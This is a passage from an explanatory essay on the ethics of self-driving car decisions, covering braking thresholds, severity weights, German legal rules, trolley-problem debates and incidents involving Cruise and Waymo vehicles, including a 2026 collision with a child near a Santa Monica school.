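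However, a crash in San Francisco in October 2023 is strong evidence that a stopped car should not always try to get out of the way. Another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath. She was seriously injured, and regulators grounded Cruise's fleet, Smart Cities Dive reported.

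Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor knock on the side, but with a person under the car, almost any movement was worse than blocking the lane. The braking formula applies here too, with *p* as the probability that someone is under the car, *L* as the harm of dragging them, and *C* as the harm of staying put. Blocking an ordinary street for a few minutes does little harm, so the car should stay still until someone has checked, even if there is only a small chance that a person is underneath. The remote worker who checks has to answer quickly, though, and many cars had to wait during the power cut.

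Cruise's car made its worst mistake after it had already stopped. It had to identify what it had hit to choose between staying and moving, so a rule of braking for anything solid, without identifying it, could not have settled the choice.

### A passenger who needs to get away

If a car always stops for people, anyone on foot can hold it in place. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and asked the woman inside for her phone number, and the car did not drive off. The software treated the men as pedestrians in its way, and waiting for pedestrians is normally right.

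Lin asked whether a car under attack should speed away, alert the police or stay where it is. Lin also expected people to exploit cars that reliably give way, for instance by cutting in front of them. A frightened human driver might creep forwards and rely on people to step aside. Letting a robotaxi do the same would be dangerous, because it would have to judge whether the people in front were threatening its passenger or just slow to cross, and pushing through a group that includes a child could be fatal. A button that let passengers order the car forwards would also be dangerous, because some would press it out of impatience.

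The car can also try to protect its passengers without threatening anyone. It can reverse if the road behind is clear, or stop far enough behind other vehicles to leave room to steer out. It can sound the horn, keep the doors locked and connect the passenger to someone who can call the police. These measures won't help if people surround the car, and locked doors become a danger if it catches fire. Passengers therefore need to be able to get out without permission from the software or a remote worker.

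### The van behind

In the running example, the car is travelling at 30 mph and the shape is 40 metres ahead. Suppose the van is eight metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car has four main options.

| Action | What happens at the shape | What happens behind |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard, within the limits of Uber's test car | Car stops 18 metres short | Van hits the car, going about 14 mph faster than it |
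| Brake steadily at 2.6 m/s² | Car stops about five metres short | Van slows in time, with nearly three metres to spare |
| Steer round it | Car misses it if it stays still | Van driver sees it too late to stop |
| Drive on | Car hits it at 30 mph | Van driver has no need to react to the car |

Steady braking is the best of these options. It commits the car to stopping, whereas a car that slows down to look again could mistake a child for a harmless object on the second look and drive into them. Steady braking also needs little more than a third of the grip that hard braking does, which helps on a wet road. Hard braking does leave a larger margin if the child runs towards the car or the distance estimate is wrong.

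If the van's driver is inattentive and takes 2.5 seconds to react, the van hits the car even if the car brakes steadily. At impact, the van is moving about 14 mph faster than the car, compared with about 23 mph faster if the car brakes hard.

The car also has to see the shape early. If it first detects the shape at 25 metres, only hard braking will stop it in time. Braking at 2.6 m/s² would leave it doing about 16 mph when it reached the shape. The child's safety then conflicts with that of the people in the van because the car noticed the shape too late. Better long-range detection therefore protects the people in the van as well as the child, and so does driving more slowly where children are likely to be.

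Steering around the shape is more dangerous than it looks, because the car has been blocking the van driver's view of it. Suppose the car moves aside one second before it would have reached the shape. The van is then about 26 metres from the shape and needs about 35 metres to stop. If the shape is a child, the van hits them at roughly 23 mph.

Lin described a similar case, in which a car is waiting for children to cross when a truck comes up behind it. The car swerves away to save its occupant from a minor injury, and the truck hits and kills the children. Lin thought that the car, or whoever programmed it, would share responsibility for the deaths because the car had been shielding the children until it moved. In the running example, the car likewise shields the child from the van as long as it stays in the lane.

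Many people will object that the van driver should have kept a safe distance. At 30 mph, a two-second gap is about 27 metres. With the reaction time and braking assumed here, about 13 metres would be enough to stop behind the hard-braking car. A driver who follows at eight metres has created much of the danger and would usually deserve most of the blame for the collision.

Blaming the driver behind is less convincing when the car in front brakes for no visible reason. In its letter to Zoox, NHTSA wrote that people behind the vehicles could not reasonably anticipate or react to the sudden braking. Cruise and Zoox both changed their software, even though a driver who runs into the car in front normally gets the blame.

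Blame also doesn't change how badly anyone is hurt. The van may be carrying a child who had no say in how closely it followed, and that child's injuries belong in *C* whoever caused them. A designer could perhaps give less weight to a tailgating driver's self-inflicted injuries, but the car can't apply that lower weight to the driver alone when a collision injures everyone in the van.

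## How should the car weigh what it might hit?

The braking formula has one value for hitting a child and another for hitting something trivial. Roads also contain dogs, bollards and parked cars, so a planner needs a severity weight for each kind of thing it might hit. It still compares the harm of a collision with the harm of braking.

Suppose a death still counts as 1 and a hard stop as 0.00001. The weight might be 0 for hitting a paper sack and 1 for hitting a person. It might be 0.01 for a utility pole, because hitting one at 30 mph could kill a passenger. If the car is certain it is approaching a pole, driving on is 1,000 times as bad as a hard stop, so it brakes.

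The car can go wrong here because either the label or the weight is wrong. It might mistake the pole for a sack and use the weight for sacks. Or it might recognise the pole, but someone has entered a weight of 0.000001 for poles. That is less than the harm of a hard stop, so the car won't brake hard even if it is certain that the object is a pole.

The car may correct a wrong label as it gets closer and its sensors pick up more detail. If it gives the wrong weight to hitting a pole, better sensors can't fix that, and they may make matters worse by making the car more certain that it sees a pole. A perception test won't find the error either, because the software labels every pole correctly. Somebody has to check the weights or watch what the car does near a pole.

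### The utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. The car was on its way to collect a passenger and was pulling over at 8 mph (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*). The poles stood at road level with no kerb, and yellow lines marked the path for vehicles. At 8 mph, firm braking stops a car in about a metre. The crash damaged the car but hurt nobody.

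Waymo's account of the fault is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). A collision could occur if four conditions coincided:

- a pole or similar permanent object stood within the road, and the car's map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception software gave the object a low damage score, Waymo's version of a severity weight;
- the object was in the car's intended path, for example while it was pulling over;
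- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

The recall covered 672 vehicles, all with the fault. The production dates of the recalled software and maps start in March 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for about two years. Waymo updated the software between 29 May and 3 June to improve its response to poles, and added the missing hard edges to its maps. Every car had both changes by 6 June, four days before Waymo filed the report.

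The report doesn't explain the low score. The software may have recognised the pole but scored it too low, or mistaken it for something soft. It may also have estimated the damage directly from the sensor data without using a label, in which case a wrong label and a wrong score are hard to tell apart.

The fourth condition means a rubbish bin beside the pole might have prevented the crash. The map is a more dependable safeguard, because a hard edge marked on it keeps the car away from a pole whatever the pole's score.

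A map can't protect a child standing in the lane, because it shows only permanent things. The child would also be in the car's path, quite possibly with nothing else nearby. An ordinary street would then meet three of the four conditions, and the child's safety would depend on the damage score and any independent collision-avoidance system. Waymo is very unlikely to have given people a low score, since a test with a pedestrian dummy would quickly reveal the mistake. It is more plausible that the software would mistake a crouching child for a sack. If it passed on only the sack's score, the planner would receive a zero, however likely it still was that the object was a child.

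### Ranking, adding up and setting limits

A designer could put the things to avoid in a strict order instead of weighting them. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) proposed the ranking that Goodall criticised, with pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then objects. They modelled it on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The car only has to sort things into three categories to follow this ranking. It doesn't have to predict injuries, which Gerdes and Thornton thought it would rarely have enough information to do.

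They also considered a weighted sum, which control engineers call a cost function. A simple one for steering is

*J* = *a* Σ *e*² + *b* Σ |Δ*δ*|

Here *e* is the car's distance from its planned path at each moment, Δ*δ* is the change in steering angle from one moment to the next, and *a* and *b* are weights. The car chooses the steering that makes *J* smallest, so a larger *b* makes the ride smoother but lets the car stray further from its path.

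A designer could add a term for hitting a pedestrian and make its weight a million times larger. Gerdes and Thornton warned that such unequal weights can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. They preferred to treat collisions as constraints, so the car considers only paths that avoid them, however sharply it must steer. They used weighted terms for comfort and for traffic rules, such as not crossing a double yellow line.

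Goodall objects that a car following a strict ranking might pursue a 1% chance of avoiding another vehicle. Suppose that braking guarantees a mild collision with a harm of 1, while accelerating brings a 99% chance of a severe one with a harm of 20. A weighted sum favours braking, because its expected harm is 1, compared with 19.8 for accelerating. A car using a strict ranking compares only the chances of hitting a vehicle, which are 100% and 99%, so it accelerates.

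Gerdes and Thornton's method partly answers Goodall. When no path satisfies every constraint, the software replaces the constraints with very large penalties, which are largest for pedestrians, and chooses the path with the lowest total penalty. In an emergency, the ranking therefore becomes a weighted sum. But this answers Goodall only if the penalty rises with the severity of the impact. If every collision with a vehicle has the same penalty, the penalty for accelerating is still 1% lower.

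The designer could also program the car to ignore small differences. For example, it could treat risks within two percentage points of each other as equal and compare the paths on the next category instead. This can make the car's ranking of paths circular. Suppose three paths have a 0%, 1.5% and 3% risk of hitting a pedestrian, and each is safer for other vehicles than the one before. The car would choose the second path over the first and the third over the second, but the first over the third.

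Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that braking, rather than evasive action, should be the default in a crash. That would rule out accelerating in Goodall's example. It wouldn't settle how hard to brake when a van is close behind, and Gerdes and Thornton's ranking doesn't help much with that either. They give the car a duty not to start a collision, which is narrower than a duty to prevent harm, so the car might give no weight to the van running into it.

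Gerdes and Thornton accepted that their ranking would sometimes lead to a worse result, such as causing serious property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They thought society might tolerate this in return for cars that clearly put human life first. That is reasonable if unavoidable collisions are as rare as they expected, but less reasonable if the ranking also applies to everyday risks.

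A weighted sum ignores who bears the risk. Goodall describes a patent in which a car between a large truck and a small car moves closer to the small car, because hitting it would do less damage overall. That reduces the total risk but puts more of it on the small car's occupants, who haven't agreed to it. Similarly, a car that always minimised injuries would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which penalises the rider who took more care.

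The result also depends on whose risk the planner counts. Most planners use only the automated vehicle's own risk or treat everyone's risk as the same, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026). Hitting a concrete gnome is more dangerous for the car's passengers than hitting a small child, so a planner that counted only the passengers' risk would give higher priority to avoiding the gnome.

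A third approach sets limits that the car must obey even if breaking one would reduce the total harm. A limit could cap the risk the car imposes on any one person or forbid it to take helmets into account. The planner then adds up the harms of each action that stays within the limits. Unlike the top category of a strict ranking, a cap lets the car consider other things once the risk to a pedestrian is low enough. If every action breaks a limit, the car needs a fallback, and Gerdes and Thornton's high costs could provide one.

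With any of these methods, someone still has to make moral choices and turn them into code. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) concluded that there was no obvious way to encode complex human morals in software.

### A dog and a concrete block

Two cases show how the methods differ. In one, a dog is standing in the lane and a van is close behind the car. In the other, the car can't stop before hitting a concrete block, but it can steer away and scrape another car in the next lane.

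| Method | Dog ahead, van behind | Concrete block ahead, car alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Treats the dog like any other object | Hits the block |
| Weighted sum | Depends on the dog's weight and the danger from the van | Scrapes the other car if that is likely to do less harm |
| Sum with a limit on risk to people | Slows gently if a hard stop would break the limit | Scrapes the other car unless that would break the limit |

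Suppose the dog's weight is 0.0001, a ten-thousandth of a person's. A car using the weighted sum would brake hard in average traffic, where a hard stop does a tenth as much harm as killing the dog, but not if the van was close enough to raise the harm of a hard stop above 0.0001. If the car was also forbidden to impose more than a one-in-a-million risk of death on people for an animal's sake, it could not brake hard even in average traffic. It could still slow gently, which does a hundredth as much harm as a hard stop.

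The weight the car gives to hitting an animal should reflect the danger to people as well as the animal's life. A child may be running after a dog, and a large animal such as a moose can come through the windscreen and kill the people inside.

The concrete block shows a worse problem with the strict ranking. Because it considers only what the car hits, it treats objects as the least important thing to avoid, even when hitting one could kill the passengers. A weighted sum can account for that danger, but only if the weight for each kind of object rises with the car's speed. A car at 30 mph has 14 times as much kinetic energy as it does at 8 mph, so a damage score that suits a pole in an alley would be far too low on a faster road.

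### Germany's rules on property, animals and people

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing such priorities down. Its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) issued 20 rules. Rule 7 gives human life top priority and requires a car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person.

The Commission had doubts about always putting property last. Property damage could include an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, either of which might hurt many people. The Commission adopted the rule anyway because the rule was technically feasible and had the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases.

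The Commission also placed highly developed animals above property because they are sentient. But this priority applies only if the car can rule out injury to people. Swerving into a parked car to save a dog may injure the passengers, so the rule would rarely protect a dog on a busy road.

In an unavoidable accident, Rule 9 strictly prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution. One reason for such a ban is the constitutional principle that all people have equal worth. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) points out in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* that letting algorithms decide matters of life and death could look like approval of the idea that some people are worth more than others.

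In 2021, Germany put parts of these rules into law. The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), the country's road traffic law as amended, requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one thing or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not give either more weight because of personal characteristics.

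The law doesn't mention animals in this provision. Kirchmair (2023) notes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that it also leaves out Rule 9's ban on offsetting victims against one another. A 2022 decree added that a car must not put its occupants' lives ahead of other people's. Kirchmair thinks these general rules still leave manufacturers a lot of freedom, because software needs much more precise instructions than human drivers do.

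### Two reasons to recognise a child

A person's age can affect the car's calculation in two ways. It can change the probability of a collision, because children are more likely than adults to run out or misjudge a gap. This is a prediction that people can check against how children behave. Age can also change the severity weight if the designer thinks a child's death is worse than an adult's, which is a judgement about what a life is worth.

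The two uses of age give different answers when someone doesn't behave as people their age usually do. A car that uses age only to predict movement should also give extra room to an adult swaying drunkenly at the kerb, because that adult is unpredictable. It has no reason to expect sudden movement from a toddler strapped into a pushchair. A car that valued children's lives more would give extra weight to the toddler but not to the drunk adult.

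It is harder to decide whether the car should account for how fragile a person is. Goodall cites a finding that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old. A designer could include that in the expected harm without valuing older people's lives more. But the car would then steer towards sturdier people, much as it would steer towards the rider with the helmet. Rule 9 would forbid this in an unavoidable accident, because physical constitution is one of the distinctions it prohibits.

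In *VLM-VPI*, Pu, Xie and Liu (2026) used a driving simulator to test a car that takes a pedestrian's age into account. One AI model described the view from the car's camera. Another used that description and the recorded movements to judge whether the pedestrian would give way and whether they were a child, an adult or a senior. If the pedestrian seemed unlikely to give way, the car braked harder as it got closer. For children, the researchers multiplied the braking distances by 1.4, so full braking began at 6.55 metres instead of 4.68. They did this because children behave less predictably and are worse at noticing danger.

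The tests covered 60 scenarios with children, and a conflict meant that the pedestrian and the car came within two seconds of colliding. Using the adult distances for children led to ten conflicts, while using the larger distances led to four. A factor of 1.2 gave seven conflicts and a factor of 1.6 gave three, so larger factors reduced conflicts, but the benefit began to level off.

Six fewer conflicts is a small basis for a safety setting. The simulated children also followed the simulator's standard walking behaviour, and the researchers didn't try larger distances for adults. The experiment shows that braking earlier helped, but it doesn't show that children need more room than adults because they are less predictable.

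The system might not have helped a child waiting at the kerb. If it judged that the child would give way, it left the car on its normal autopilot with no extra margin. It wrongly made that judgement about three of the 40 simulated children who did not give way. It also consulted the AI models only when the pedestrian was within 15 metres, but a car at 30 mph needs 22 metres to stop. In a separate test on real street footage, which involved no braking, it correctly judged the intentions of six out of eight children and all eight adults.

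### Does extra caution weigh people by age?

Germany's ban on weighing people by age doesn't forbid larger margins for children, because it applies when the car can't avoid endangering someone. Slowing for a child at the kerb is meant to prevent that situation. The Commission's Rule 5 supports this by calling for cars to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

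German law seems to require the extra caution:

1. A driverless car must obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers.
2. Those rules require drivers to take particular care around children.
3. So a driverless car must take particular care around children.

The first premise comes from the 2021 Act. The second comes from the traffic code published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, which requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake so as not to endanger children, older people or people who need help. To comply, the car must either recognise children or treat every pedestrian as a possible child.

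Austria's traffic code, published on the legal website JUSLINE, normally lets road users trust others to follow the rules. The exceptions include people who appear to be children, people with white sticks, and anyone whose conduct shows that they can't understand the dangers of traffic. Drivers can't count on any of these people to keep out of the way, which explains the exceptions without assuming that their lives are worth more than anyone else's.

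The ban is harder to apply when caution puts someone else at risk. Suppose the car brakes hard for a child at the kerb and endangers the people in the van. If the car gives everyone's death the same weight, it uses the child's age only to predict movement. If the designer has doubled the weight for children, the car exposes the van's occupants to extra risk because of the child's age. It may do this long before an accident is unavoidable, so the wording of the ban might not cover it. Regulators could close that gap by requiring equal severity weights for all people at all times, while still allowing any prediction of movement that the evidence supports.

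### The Moral Machine

In the Moral Machine, an online survey that Awad and colleagues published in 2018, over two million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it must kill someone. The choices included children and elderly people, doctors and homeless people, and groups of different sizes. People tended to spare the young over the old, which is the sort of distinction that Rule 9 prohibits.

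The preference has an argument behind it:

1. A death is worse the more years of life it takes away.
2. A child usually has more years left than an adult.
3. So a child's death is usually worse.
4. So the car should give it more weight.

The first premise also implies that a healthy person's death is worse than a terminally ill person's, which many people who want to favour children would not accept. Someone can also accept the third step but reject the fourth, because people may have an equal claim to protection even if some would lose more than others.

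The survey is weak evidence about what cars should do. Respondents had to choose one group or the other, which can make them seem to favour unequal treatment more than they do. Bigman and Gray criticised this and added the option of treating both groups equally. According to Kirchmair, people still preferred to save more people after that change. Respondents were also told exactly who was in the road, whereas a car may not know whether the shape ahead is a person at all. Kirchmair reports that, according to one of the survey's authors, the team included personal features to show the danger of relying purely on public intuitions.

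Kirchmair doesn't think regulators should ignore such surveys, because self-driving cars need public acceptance and a strong public preference may reveal something that moral theorists have missed. That is a good reason to ask people why they would spare a child, but not to copy their preferences into a table of severity weights. The survey results also don't show how much larger a child's weight should be.

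Giving a child's death moderately more weight than an adult's would not change whether the car brakes hard for the knee-high shape. In the earlier worked example, the car already brakes for every shape the classifier flags as a child. An unflagged shape has about a one-in-a-million chance of being a child, so the car would start braking hard for unflagged shapes only if a child's death counted about ten times as much as an adult's.

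## Is this a trolley problem?

For most of the car's approach, this isn't a trolley problem. In a trolley problem, someone must choose between harming different people and knows what each choice will do. The car can't tell whether the knee-high shape is a person, and it can probably avoid harming anyone by braking steadily. The situation becomes more like a trolley problem if the car detects the shape late and has fewer options.

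| Feature | Trolley case | Knee-high shape with a van behind |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Known in advance | Uncertain, as is whether anyone is there |
| Options | Usually two, both fatal to someone | Several, at least one of them probably harmless |
| Decision | One choice by one person | A policy that designers set beforehand, which the car applies many times a second |
| People at risk | Definitely someone on each side | Possibly a child in front, definitely someone in the van |

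If there were no van, there would be only a possible person on one side and nobody on the other.

Uncertainty changes the problem even if everything else stays the same. Suppose fog covers Foot's tram tracks. The five shapes ahead are either all workmen or all sacks of sand, and the driver can clearly see one man on the other track. If the probability that the shapes are men is *p*, staying on course kills 5*p* people on average and turning kills one, so turning saves lives on average only if *p* is above 0.2. Many people would want the driver to be much surer than that before killing a man in plain view, so the moral question remains. But the driver now also has to decide how much certainty is enough to act on, as the car does.

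### The case against the comparison

Critics of the trolley comparison make several points that together form an argument:

1. Cars very rarely have to choose whom to hit.
2. Trolley cases assume knowledge that a car doesn't have.
3. Ordinary choices, such as speed and following distance, matter more.
4. So designers should work on those choices instead of on trolley cases.

The first premise has some support but no good data. In *Yikes*, Templeton (2016) had never read of a death or serious injury in which the driver could not avoid a crash but could choose whom to hit, and guessed that such crashes were probably hundreds of billions of miles apart. In these stories, the car has often lost its brakes but can still steer accurately enough to choose a victim. Templeton thought self-driving cars would never lose their brakes completely because they have two independent braking systems. That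 claim is too strong, but complete brake failure with accurate steering is certainly unusual.

Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* replies that people drive about 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, by some estimates. One case per 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 cases a year. One per 300 billion miles, which is closer to Templeton's guess, would mean about 40. At either rate, Waymo's fleet would probably not have encountered a case in its nearly 200 million miles. Nobody has counted the cases, though, and Templeton called for research to do so.

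Templeton also argued that delaying self-driving cars to solve these cases could lead to more deaths than it prevented. If one such case occurred for every 1,000 of the world's 1.2 million annual road deaths, and a better choice always saved one life, perfect choices would save 1,200 lives a year. If self-driving cars halved road deaths, they would save about 1,600 lives a day, so a one-day delay would lose more lives than a year of perfect choices would save. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the delay happens once while the better choices save lives every year. But designers can add those choices later, as Templeton recommended.

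The second premise is correct about nearly all driving. Roff adds that it makes trolley cases hard to train for. A system that learns from rewards might need to practise them hundreds or thousands of times, and somebody would have to specify the right answer first. Nyholm and Smids made a similar point about uncertainty in 2016, along with two others. Designers plan for crashes in advance and as a group, whereas a bystander decides alone and on the spot. Designers also have to consider who is legally and morally responsible, which trolley cases usually leave out.

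Krügel tried to account for uncertainty with a "continuous trolley problem", in which people distribute risk instead of choosing who dies. Participants cared about more than avoiding collisions, and they were willing to take some risk themselves to protect other road users. This result is more encouraging than those of the surveys Templeton mentions, in which people wanted cars to sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians but were much less willing to buy such a car.

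The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues for the third premise. Himmelreich worked with engineers at Stanford and was surprised that they spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. In an article for The Conversation after the Tempe crash, Himmelreich pointed out that a car going faster than walking pace can't avoid a child who runs out at the last second. Walking pace is too slow for most journeys, so someone must decide how much safety to give up for mobility. That decision affects every trip, and if all cars run similar software, it amounts to a public policy. Himmelreich therefore wants a city or a society to agree on the answer. In *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, an interview with Justice Everywhere, Himmelreich called it a mistake to treat the ethics of unavoidable crashes as a trolley problem.

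These premises show that designers should spend most of their effort on ordinary driving. Trolley cases may still be useful, because a case can be worth thinking about even if it never happens.

### What trolley cases are good for

Goodall criticises the trolley comparison but sees two uses for it. Changing one detail of a case at a time can reveal why people find one action acceptable and another wrong. Extreme cases can also expose a bad rule before anyone puts it in a car. Goodall worries, though, that people will dismiss the whole subject by showing that trolley cases are unrealistic and wrongly concluding that cars raise no ethical questions.

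Keeling, another philosopher, argued in 2020 that trolley cases can inform the ethics of automated vehicles even if they never occur on the road. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, compares them to laboratory experiments. A physicist drops a feather in a vacuum to remove air resistance, not to predict how feathers fall outdoors. Trolley cases likewise assume certainty to remove a distraction, so criticising them as unrealistic misses the point. Their results still need adjusting before anyone applies them to a road, where outcomes are uncertain.

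Trolley cases are much less useful for testing software. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) describes researchers who use survey answers to such dilemmas as a benchmark, scoring an algorithm by how well its choices match the majority's. LaCroix objects that this measures agreement with public opinion, which may be wrong, and that the dilemmas were never meant to supply correct answers. A high score also wouldn't show that a car drives safely in ordinary situations, such as passing a school.

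Roff also doubts that trolley cases help to choose between moral theories. Roff argues that the car has no dilemma to solve if killing is wrong regardless of the numbers, and that it should simply kill fewer people if only the numbers matter. But many people hold a view between these, in which numbers matter but some ways of saving people are wrong. Trolley cases are useful for working out which ways are wrong.

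### Should the car swerve into someone else?

Lawlor uses trolley cases to argue that a car should not swerve out of its path if that puts other people at risk. In one example, set in Britain, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One runs across and gets clear of the approaching car's lane. Five follow too late to get clear, and the seventh stays on the pavement. The car can't stop in time, so it can brake and hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left and hit the person on the pavement.

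If only the number of deaths mattered, swerving left would be as good as swerving right. Most people think it is worse. Lawlor then imagines a trolley with three tracks, five people on the one ahead and one person on each of the others. There, someone willing to turn the trolley has no reason to avoid the left-hand track in particular. So what makes the difference on the road must be something that the trolley case lacks, and Lawlor suggests that it is the pavement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

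1. People should be able to rely on being safe in places where they are entitled to be, such as a pavement, a crossing or a clear lane.
2. If cars swerve to reduce casualties, people who run into the road can put others in those places in danger.
3. So a car should not swerve into people in those places, even to save more lives.

The first runner is also in such a place, because she judged the gap correctly and left the car's lane. She would have been fine if the other five had not been there.

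Lawlor bases the rule on where people are, not on whether the five are to blame for their own danger, because a car can't reliably judge blame. In another example, a strong wind blows two pedestrians into the road. They have done nothing wrong, but the car still should not mount the pavement and hit someone else. The rule also works for children, who may be too young to deserve any blame.

Lawlor's argument is convincing when the car would definitely hit someone on the pavement, but less so for small risks. A ban on imposing any risk would forbid swerving to save five people even if the chance of injuring a bystander were one in a million. Lawlor sometimes describes the rule as a strong presumption, which could allow an exception, but the designer still needs a number for how much risk the car may impose on a bystander.

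Gerdes, who proposed the strict ranking with Thornton, has since used traffic law to reach a conclusion similar to Lawlor's. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes describes work with Ford on applying the existing social contract of driving to automated cars. Under that contract, drivers owe a duty of care to everyone on the road. They should follow traffic laws unless they have to break one to avoid a collision, and even then they must not violate their duty to someone else.

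Gerdes thinks a self-driving car should resolve a conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. For example, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way. If another car is coming, the self-driving car must stay in its lane and do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist. It should not estimate whether the people in the oncoming car would suffer less than the cyclist, partly because it can't predict crash injuries well enough.

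This gives engineers usable rules, such as keeping a safe following distance and driving at a prudent speed. The idea that someone created the conflict is harder to apply to a toddler in the road, who has broken no moral duty. But the car would still have to do all it could to avoid the toddler, so Gerdes and Lawlor would probably want it to act the same way.

Neither Lawlor's argument nor Gerdes's proposal settles how hard the car should brake for the knee-high shape. Lawlor's argument is about swerving, but hard braking endangers the people in the van even if the car doesn't swerve. Under Gerdes's proposal, braking for a child is clearly part of the duty of care, but braking hard for a paper sack with a van close behind might violate the duty to the van's occupants. The car therefore still needs to know how likely the shape is to be a child.

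### A child between stopped cars

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video from the school and the car. At about 8.30 am, in clear weather, the car dropped off a passenger in front of the school, then turned left and drove north, empty, at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The car braked but hit her with its front right side. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

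According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact.

By this account, the car easily told the child from a harmless object. It also did not face a trolley problem. There were no passengers in the car, and neither the company nor the investigators mention anyone close behind. Swerving might have endangered other children, and Templeton, Lawlor and Gerdes would all recommend braking in the lane. The disputed choice is the car's speed before she appeared.

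If the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, the same braking would have stopped a car that started about 1 mph slower in the same distance. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre, whatever its starting speed. Here the square fell by 17² − 6², or 253, so a car starting at √253, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped.

The street's 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, or 1.6 seconds away at 17 mph. At 15 mph, the car would have stopped before hitting the girl, with about a tenth of its braking distance to spare. It would also have arrived slightly later. She had come from the left and was already in front of the car's right headlight, so it might have missed her even without stopping completely.

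None of this shows that the car was speeding. The limit where it hit her was 25 mph, and the car could have obeyed both limits by leaving the 15 mph zone at 15 mph and then accelerating gently. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside that zone.

### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

Waymo says its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times as much kinetic energy as one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

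The Robot Report noted that the figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released video of the crash. The figure would also change noticeably if the modelled human reacted slightly faster or slower. If both drivers braked at 8 m/s², the human would have started braking only about a quarter of a second after the Waymo did.

A bigger limitation is that the comparison assumes the human was driving at the Waymo's speed. A careful parent who saw children, stopped cars and a crossing guard might have been driving more slowly. A driver going about 12 mph would have stopped in time despite reacting later than the Waymo, given the same assumed braking and the modelled human's delay. Plenty of human drivers would have been going faster, though. William Riggs, an academic who studies automated vehicles, told KQED that many people exceed the limit in school zones, whereas Waymos obey it, and that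 a faster collision would have been much more severe. The model therefore works well enough for comparing reactions, but it can't be used to judge whether the car should have been going slower.

### Speed near hidden children

The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating the same question. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it asks whether the car showed "appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while NTSB investigators describe vehicles queuing at a stop sign. Either way, the car could not see her until she was almost in front of it, although there were many visible signs that a child might appear.

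The table below shows how much the car's speed matters when a child comes out from behind an obstacle. It assumes that the car takes 0.2 seconds to begin braking and then slows at 8 m/s². The child appears 4.7 metres ahead, a distance chosen so that the result at 17 mph matches Waymo's account.

| Speed before the child appears | Result | Time to drive 100 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | Stops 2.5 metres short | 22 seconds |
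| 15 mph | Stops half a metre short | 15 seconds |
| 17 mph | Hits the child at 6 mph | 13 seconds |
| 20 mph | Hits the child at 13 mph | 11 seconds |
| 25 mph | Hits the child at 21 mph | 9 seconds |

About six seconds of driving therefore make the difference between stopping in time and hitting a child at 21 mph. The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, so obeying it would not have been enough to prevent the collision.

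This supports Himmelreich's view that the important ethical choices come before the emergency. It also shows why no speed fully solves the problem. Under these assumptions, a car at 15 mph needs just over four metres to stop, so it would still hit a child who appeared two metres ahead and stayed in its path. If she was already in its path when she appeared, a car at 10 mph would either just stop in time or just fail to. Driving at 10 mph past a school for a few minutes each morning seems a small inconvenience, but doing so past every parked car in a city would make the service almost useless.

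A designer can choose the speed the same way as the braking threshold, by weighing the delay and any danger from impatient drivers behind against the harm that slowing down is likely to prevent. Seeing several children on the pavement is a good reason to expect another child behind an SUV, so cars do have a reason to tell children from adults, although Templeton thought they had none.

Federal investigators had not yet said whether the Waymo was going too fast. On 28 January, NHTSA opened its investigation, which covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the investigation on 9 November but reported no outcome. NTSB investigators published their preliminary account in March but have not determined a probable cause.

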